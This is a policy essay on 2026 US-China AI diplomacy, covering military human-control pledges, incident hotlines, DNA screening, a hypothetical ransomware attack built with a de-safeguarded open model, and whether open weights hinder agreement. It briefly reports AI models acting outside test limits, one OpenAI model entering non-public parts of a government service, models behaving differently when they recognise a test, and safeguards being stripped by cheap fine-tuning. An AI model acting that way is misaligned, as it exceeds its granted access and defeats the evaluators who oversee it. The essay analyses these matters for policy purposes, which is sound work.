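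The two militaries could at least make their records harder to falsify. After an operation, an army would log every recommendation and approval, then run the log through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It would give the other side only the code, which reveals almost nothing about the log's contents. If the governments later disputed a strike, the army could hand over the log, and the other side could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed the log. This would help after an accident that both sides wanted to explain, but a government that planned to cheat could enter false approvals from the start.

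So a promise about military decisions has to rest mostly on self-interest. A government will keep it if

r + dL ≥ s

where r is the harm the government expects to suffer from mistakes that a human would have caught, d is the chance that the other side discovers a breach, L is what the government would then lose, and s is the military advantage of letting software act alone. Because the software is hidden, d is close to zero, and the promise holds only if r is at least as large as s.

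That is easy to believe of nuclear weapons, because saving a few seconds gains little and a mistake could destroy the country that made it. It is harder to believe of drones cut off from their operators by enemy jamming, because software that acts alone may be the only way to keep fighting. According to an article on China-US Focus, parallel statements by the two governments are hard to verify and enforce. This objection seems much stronger against the Shenzhen understanding than against the nuclear statement.

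Negotiators could make progress by agreeing on specific weapons instead of defining "major" for all weapons. Brookings describes several criteria for choosing them, including how soon armed forces could field a weapon and how badly it might harm civilians.

### Defending against people neither government controls

During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). When China announced the dialogue five days later, it didn't mention non-state actors (Xinhua 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). By September Xi was calling for joint work against misuse, so the two positions may have moved closer. Bessent wanted to make sure non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models",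 as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander. But non-state actors already have open-weight models, so for those models a protocol can only address what they do next.

Coordinating software fixes would probably help most against hackers, since models such as GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack. A software company could warn large users in both countries before publishing a fix, so that they are ready to install it the same day.

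Chinese defenders currently can't use the best American tools for finding flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets other organizations use Mythos to secure their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. They consider sharing such access too politically toxic in Washington even to put on the agenda.

Sharing security flaws is also risky, because anyone who learns of one before it is fixed can use it to attack. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and many American specialists suspect that Chinese intelligence services use the reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations. The two governments might therefore share only flaws for which a fix is ready, a day or so before publication, to leave little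 time for abuse.

Sharing testing methods would reveal less. The governments could exchange rules for how many times to run a test, how hard to try to remove a model's refusals, and how to score the results, while keeping the questions private. An American and a Chinese institute could practice by testing the same open model file and working out why their scores differ. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two harder topics at a Brookings event in October: how to build test environments that a model can't escape, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

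In biology, the obvious joint defense is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Someone trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence can order pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. If only American suppliers did this, the customer could order from China, so a common standard would be much more effective than two separate ones. Screening would work whether the customer had help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

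A customer could still divide an order among several suppliers so that none recognized it. To catch this, suppliers in both countries would have to share information about suspicious orders, and legitimate customers would worry about exposing their research. Screening also wouldn't stop someone who already has a sample of a pathogen or owns a machine that makes DNA. But neither government would have to weaken its own AI industry to adopt it. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

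### Will anyone answer the incident channel?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. A 2024 article in Lawfare used that precedent to argue for an AI hotline covering both civilian and military systems.

The United States and China already have crisis lines, but their record is poor. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a midair collision near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the two countries' Defense Telephone Link during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. Calls on that link require 48 hours' notice, and the people on it may not know enough about AI to judge what has happened.

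If Beijing decides on political grounds whether to answer a call, a faster line won't solve the problem. But in a 2024 discussion published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a participant named Zhao said China typically prefers private, direct contact when it is worried about escalation. Its officials may be more willing to answer a line they already use for routine matters. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency.

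Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, offer a design. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces meet regularly about safety at sea. A standing AI body would do four jobs:

- agree on definitions and categories of incidents
- exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- set procedures for notifying the other side
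- review incidents afterwards

The last job may matter most for trust, because only a later review can show whether a government's first explanation was honest.

The channel would also need the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva talks drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with technical agencies in support. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited sources who expected US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the US side. Neither the Chinese department nor the US Treasury is an obvious place to send an urgent warning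 about a hacked power station. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that Bessent gave no start date for the channel or details of how officials would handle an alert.

Some incidents might belong on a military channel instead of this one. ABC News reported that the two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If an AI-controlled drone strayed across a border, officials would have to know which channel to use.

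### A ransomware attack in two countries

Suppose a criminal group in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, trains away its refusals and runs it on rented servers. A software company then publishes a fix for a flaw in its hospital records system. The group uses the model to analyze the fix and build an attack from it. Within two days, the attack locks the records of hospitals in Ohio and Zhejiang that haven't installed the fix, and the group demands payment.

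Each hospital would call its own authorities. No developer would have seen the group's requests, so at first nobody would know that AI was involved. American investigators would then find a server holding a Chinese model, while Chinese investigators would trace the attack in China to an American cloud company's server. Each government would have evidence that seems to implicate the other, although anyone can download the model or rent the server.

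| Information | Would it go through the channel? | Who would act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw and the fix | Yes, at once | Hospitals and the software company |
| Addresses of the attackers' servers, and codes identifying their files | Yes, at once | Cloud companies, network operators and police |
| Whether the sender suspects a state | Yes, with its degree of confidence | Senior officials deciding how to respond |
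| Which model the group used, and how it had changed it | Yes, in outline | Government testers and the model's developer |
| The instructions that produced the attack | Perhaps, to agreed testers only | Government testers |
| Patient records and maps of hospital networks | No | Nobody abroad |
| How intelligence agencies found the servers | No | Nobody abroad |

The model's developer could help testers reproduce the attack, but police in the third country would have to make the arrests. The most valuable message would simply tell other hospitals in both countries which fix to install that day.

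Standard incident reports are an awkward fit for open models. *Incident reporting*, an existing proposal, would have each government report within 48 hours, briefly describing the failure, its impact, whether it is contained and what will follow. The hospital attack would probably qualify, since one proposed trigger is disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. But the attack would be over by the deadline. The government would also struggle to say whether the failure was contained, because police can seize the server while the group keeps another copy of the model.

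According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the channel Bessent described would let either government notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Under a literal reading, Beijing would have to send the alert about the hospital attack, because the model came from China, even if the Americans found the server first. If the group had used Mistral's Large 4, neither government would have to report anything. A better rule would be for whichever government discovers an attack to warn the other, whatever the model's origin.

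Nothing sent through the channel could prove that a state wasn't responsible. A government that had carried out the attack could have used the same public model and sent the same denial. Sharing server logs or freezing the group's accounts would be better evidence of good faith than a message, though a determined government could stage these too.

### Is a narrow exchange enough?

Christopher LaRoche objects in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves an alert and no common understanding of how to respond. EconoTimes reports LaRoche's concern that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The hospital case supports LaRoche's objection, because officials without criteria might wait until they were certain, and by then their alert could look like an accusation.

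Even at home, the United States hasn't settled who is responsible for what in an AI incident. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the work still to do. When an open model has been modified, its developer may be abroad, and a criminal may be both its deployer and its user.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, would start without full criteria. According to China Daily, he proposes "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about incidents, beginning with some that are already public. For instance, EconoTimes describes an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The two governments could discuss whether Beijing would have expected a call if the service had been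 Chinese. Working through ten such cases might produce usable criteria faster than negotiating an abstract definition. But public cases are useless as warnings, so each side would eventually have to share something the other didn't know.

Chan also warned that distrust could hold back the exchange. But Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua, argues that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

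A deeper disagreement is over whether the talks should involve bargaining at all. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude such trades and instead have each side explain how it tests for dangers and reduces them, then adopt whatever it found useful. They would discuss the security of open models but not press China to stop releasing them, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

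James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects arms control as a framework for now. He argues that standards and guidelines are more realistic because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need.

MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right to favor an exchange of methods for the next few months, because it requires neither government to give up anything or inspect the other. Their approach would do little about a developer determined to publish a dangerous model. They accept that red lines and release restrictions might come later, after smaller steps have rebuilt some trust, but there may not be time to wait. If an open model gave real help with a biological weapon next year, the two governments might have better tests and a working telephone line, but still no agreed way to hold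 back the next model.

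## Are open weights the main obstacle to an agreement?

Open weights are probably not the main obstacle. Even if nobody had ever published a model's weights, the US and China would almost certainly still be far from binding limits on AI. They haven't agreed to limit closed models either, although a handful of companies control the best ones. Their first official talks on AI, in May 2024, stalled eight months before DeepSeek's R1 made open models a major worry in Washington. The two countries also have no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, even though nuclear weapons are much harder to copy than published weights.

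Open weights explain less of the delay than distrust, American fear of losing the lead, the dispute over chips and weak government institutions do. They make some of these problems worse, but they also give the two governments a few reasons to cooperate.

### Distrust and China's record in arms control

McGuire makes the fullest case for distrust in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published before the May summit. McGuire led AI policy toward China on Joe Biden's National Security Council. According to the article, China has long refused to accept substantive arms control with the United States. Leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the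 Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and the partial test ban within nine months.

McGuire, whose argument barely involves open weights, expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control and to worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with a dangerous model.

The history of refusal is good evidence, but other parts of the case are weaker. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control promises but gives no example. The claim that any AI agreement would be "impossible to verify" is too sweeping, since anyone can see whether a company has published weights. McGuire also thought nuclear launch decisions were probably the only military use of AI that both countries would give up. By November, as AsiaOne reported, Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions generally, but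 the terms were too loose to refute McGuire's view.

The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, argues that Beijing strongly favors arms control on AI, partly because it "intends to cheat". McGuire thinks Beijing hardly wants arms control. They can't both be right, which suggests that outsiders know little about what Beijing wants.

The suspicion is mutual and extends to closed models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged American surveillance, and that the State Department has told its embassies to publicize the dangers of Chinese models.

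### A lead that Trump doesn't want to risk

Washington's own reluctance is at least as well documented. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks.

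According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Trump posted on the day of the White House summit that AI should stay "exactly where it is", while Xi seemed more open to setting boundaries. Trump softened a little in November, saying he didn't "mind guardrails" but rejecting any strict enough to let China get far ahead. He claimed that China put no comparable limits on AI (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). China does regulate public AI services, and three weeks before Trump's remarks it had proposed export licenses for its strongest models.

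Some of this may be bargaining, but it matches American policy, which still leaves testing of new models before release voluntary. A president who believes that the winner takes everything has a reason to refuse a training limit even if every model is closed. Open weights probably strengthen that reluctance by making the American lead look fragile. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 "rattled" Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models.

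### The fight over chips

McGuire says Chinese diplomats used the Geneva talks to complain about export controls on chips. Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called those controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms will have, so Beijing has a strong reason to raise the subject whenever the two sides meet.

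McGuire would tighten the controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, Beijing would then fear the gap enough to accept limits on itself in return for modest ones on the United States. This plan addresses only Beijing's reluctance. If Washington won't risk a lead of eight months, it seems even less likely to bargain away part of a lead of two years.

Open weights also make the pressure less effective. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, concludes that an open ecosystem lets Chinese developers work close to the frontier despite few chips. People have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone, and wide adoption speeds up improvement. If McGuire is right that only a growing gap will bring Beijing to sign, open weights are an obstacle because they help keep the gap small. But they don't seem to have made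 Beijing care less about chips, which it was still complaining about in September.

### Who would carry out an agreement?

Asia Society blames an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models aren't the people with the power to make decisions.

In the United States, CAISI has the most testing expertise but no authority over releases. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of earlier work at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, though it had resumed by July. In China, the nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. China's foreign ministry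 can lead the talks, but it can't give orders to the armed forces or the economic planners.

This explains well why the September agreement produced a dialogue and an alert channel with so few details. It is a less convincing reason for the lack of binding limits, because governments can build capacity when they want an agreement. The United States, for example, created its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, two years before the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Asia Society also concedes that distrust and competition remain fundamental.

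Accounts also conflict on who staffed the Geneva talks. Asia Society says generalists did, while McGuire, who worked on the policy, says the Americans sent leading technical experts. If McGuire is right, expertise on one side was not enough to produce an agreement.

### Could open weights make agreement easier?

In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper call open models an unusually promising place to start, partly because anyone can inspect them. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to judge its safety, but Washington tends to interpret this as a request for American technology. Open models would ease this problem because both sides already have the weights.

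The two countries also face the same misuse, because open models cross borders easily. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies made 41 percent of the models people download from it. Both governments want open models to flourish, so both would suffer if a disaster turned the public against the models. Loke and Casper call such a disaster a "Chernobyl Moment" that officials on both sides should want to avoid.

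However, the fear of AI that the US and China share doesn't depend on open weights. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* cites a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests. Most of those companies keep their best models closed.

A more ambitious argument is that open models reduce what anyone can gain by racing. The basic idea comes from jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Let f(x) be what a customer would pay per day for a model that cost x to train. If the best free model cost o to train, a developer can charge only for the difference. With n customers, and T days before a free model catches up, its profit is at most

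nT[f(x) − f(o)] − x

Open models lower this profit by raising f(o) and shortening T. Some developers will then decide that a new model isn't worth training, and others will spend less on training one.

That may be true of companies, but governments also want a military advantage, and a few months' lead could be valuable however good the free models are. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, even treat publishing a model as a move in a winner-takes-all race, which fits a company that is behind and wants to undercut the leader. So far the spread of open models hasn't visibly slowed progress at the frontier.

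Openness might still help by showing each side what the other can do. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities makes everyone better off when winning is less decisive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes another model, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two rival firms to keep to a slower pace. But this benefit is small for now, because published weights reveal nothing about the closed models that matter most to a rival.

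### Would restriction make AI less safe?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine safety unless governments provide a supervised alternative. People who lose access to open models turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers under weaker rules, all of which get less oversight. Others come to depend on foreign cloud companies, since only 30 countries have public cloud centers with AI chips.

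Gomes adds that keeping a model's weights closed doesn't prevent users from removing its safeguards by fine-tuning. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, using ten training examples on OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than the argument for it. In one survey, 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people ignore their employer's rules, but it doesn't show that a release threshold would increase dangerous misuse. Chip smuggling, another of Gomes's examples, counts just as much against the hardware controls that Gomes prefers. Displacement should be modest if an agreement withheld only new models above a high threshold, because everyone could keep using the existing ones.

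Gomes's own plan also contains something close to such a threshold. Models trained with roughly as much computation as today's frontier models would run only on approved machines that prevent unauthorized copying. This seems to rule out posting them for anyone to download.

Amodei gave the best reply in July, when he set out Anthropic's position. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, he accepts that closed models can be misused too, but considers open ones riskier because they are hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw. His strongest example, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, is biology, where defenses take so long to build that giving defenders the same model wouldn't protect people in time.

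Anthropic sells closed models and would profit from weaker competition from open models, but the point about biology still holds. Amodei doesn't want a ban either. Anthropic asks for mandatory safety tests, a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls. The tests could fit into an agreement with China, but tighter chip controls would aggravate the dispute that dominated the Geneva talks.

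Gomes's argument is stronger for most models, because they bring wide benefits and their users would find substitutes. But if a model could give real help with a pathogen, the harm from a single misuse could outweigh the effect of many users switching to substitutes, so Amodei's argument is stronger in that case.

### Less likely, less effective or less worthwhile?

People who call open weights an obstacle may mean that they make governments less likely to sign an agreement, make the agreement less effective, or make it no longer worth having. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for another. Suppose an agreement would prevent 10 units of harm if all models were closed but only 6 with open weights, and its drawbacks are equivalent to 3 units of harm. Open weights make this agreement much less effective, but it is still worth signing.

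| | Do open weights make signing less likely? | Do they make it less effective? | Is it still worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Slightly, if at all | Yes | Yes, if monitoring works |
| Release threshold | Yes, because both countries value open releases | Yes | Probably for biology, and as a delay for hacking |
| Use commitment | No | Hardly | Yes |

Trump and McGuire's objections would apply just as much to a training limit if all models were closed. Open weights make such a limit easier to evade, since an evader can start from a published model, but the limit could still keep new capabilities from everyone.

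Open weights hinder agreement most when the proposal is a release threshold, mainly for commercial and political reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that pressing China to restrict open models would contradict Washington's policy of encouraging American ones. Both countries' enthusiasm for open models, which Loke and Casper count as common ground, makes it easier to agree on safety standards but harder to agree on withholding any model's weights.

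Earlier releases and foreign developers would also make a threshold less effective. MacCarthy says the enforcement problem is offshore facilities and companies, "not open weight AI models", and recommends cooperation with China. That is only partly right, since offshore servers are such a problem because anyone can copy the weights onto them. Cooperation could still keep the next, more dangerous model off those servers for a while.

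The US and China have made the most progress on promises about how AI is used. These nonbinding promises grew broader between Lima in 2024 and Shenzhen in 2026, even though open models became far more capable over the same period.
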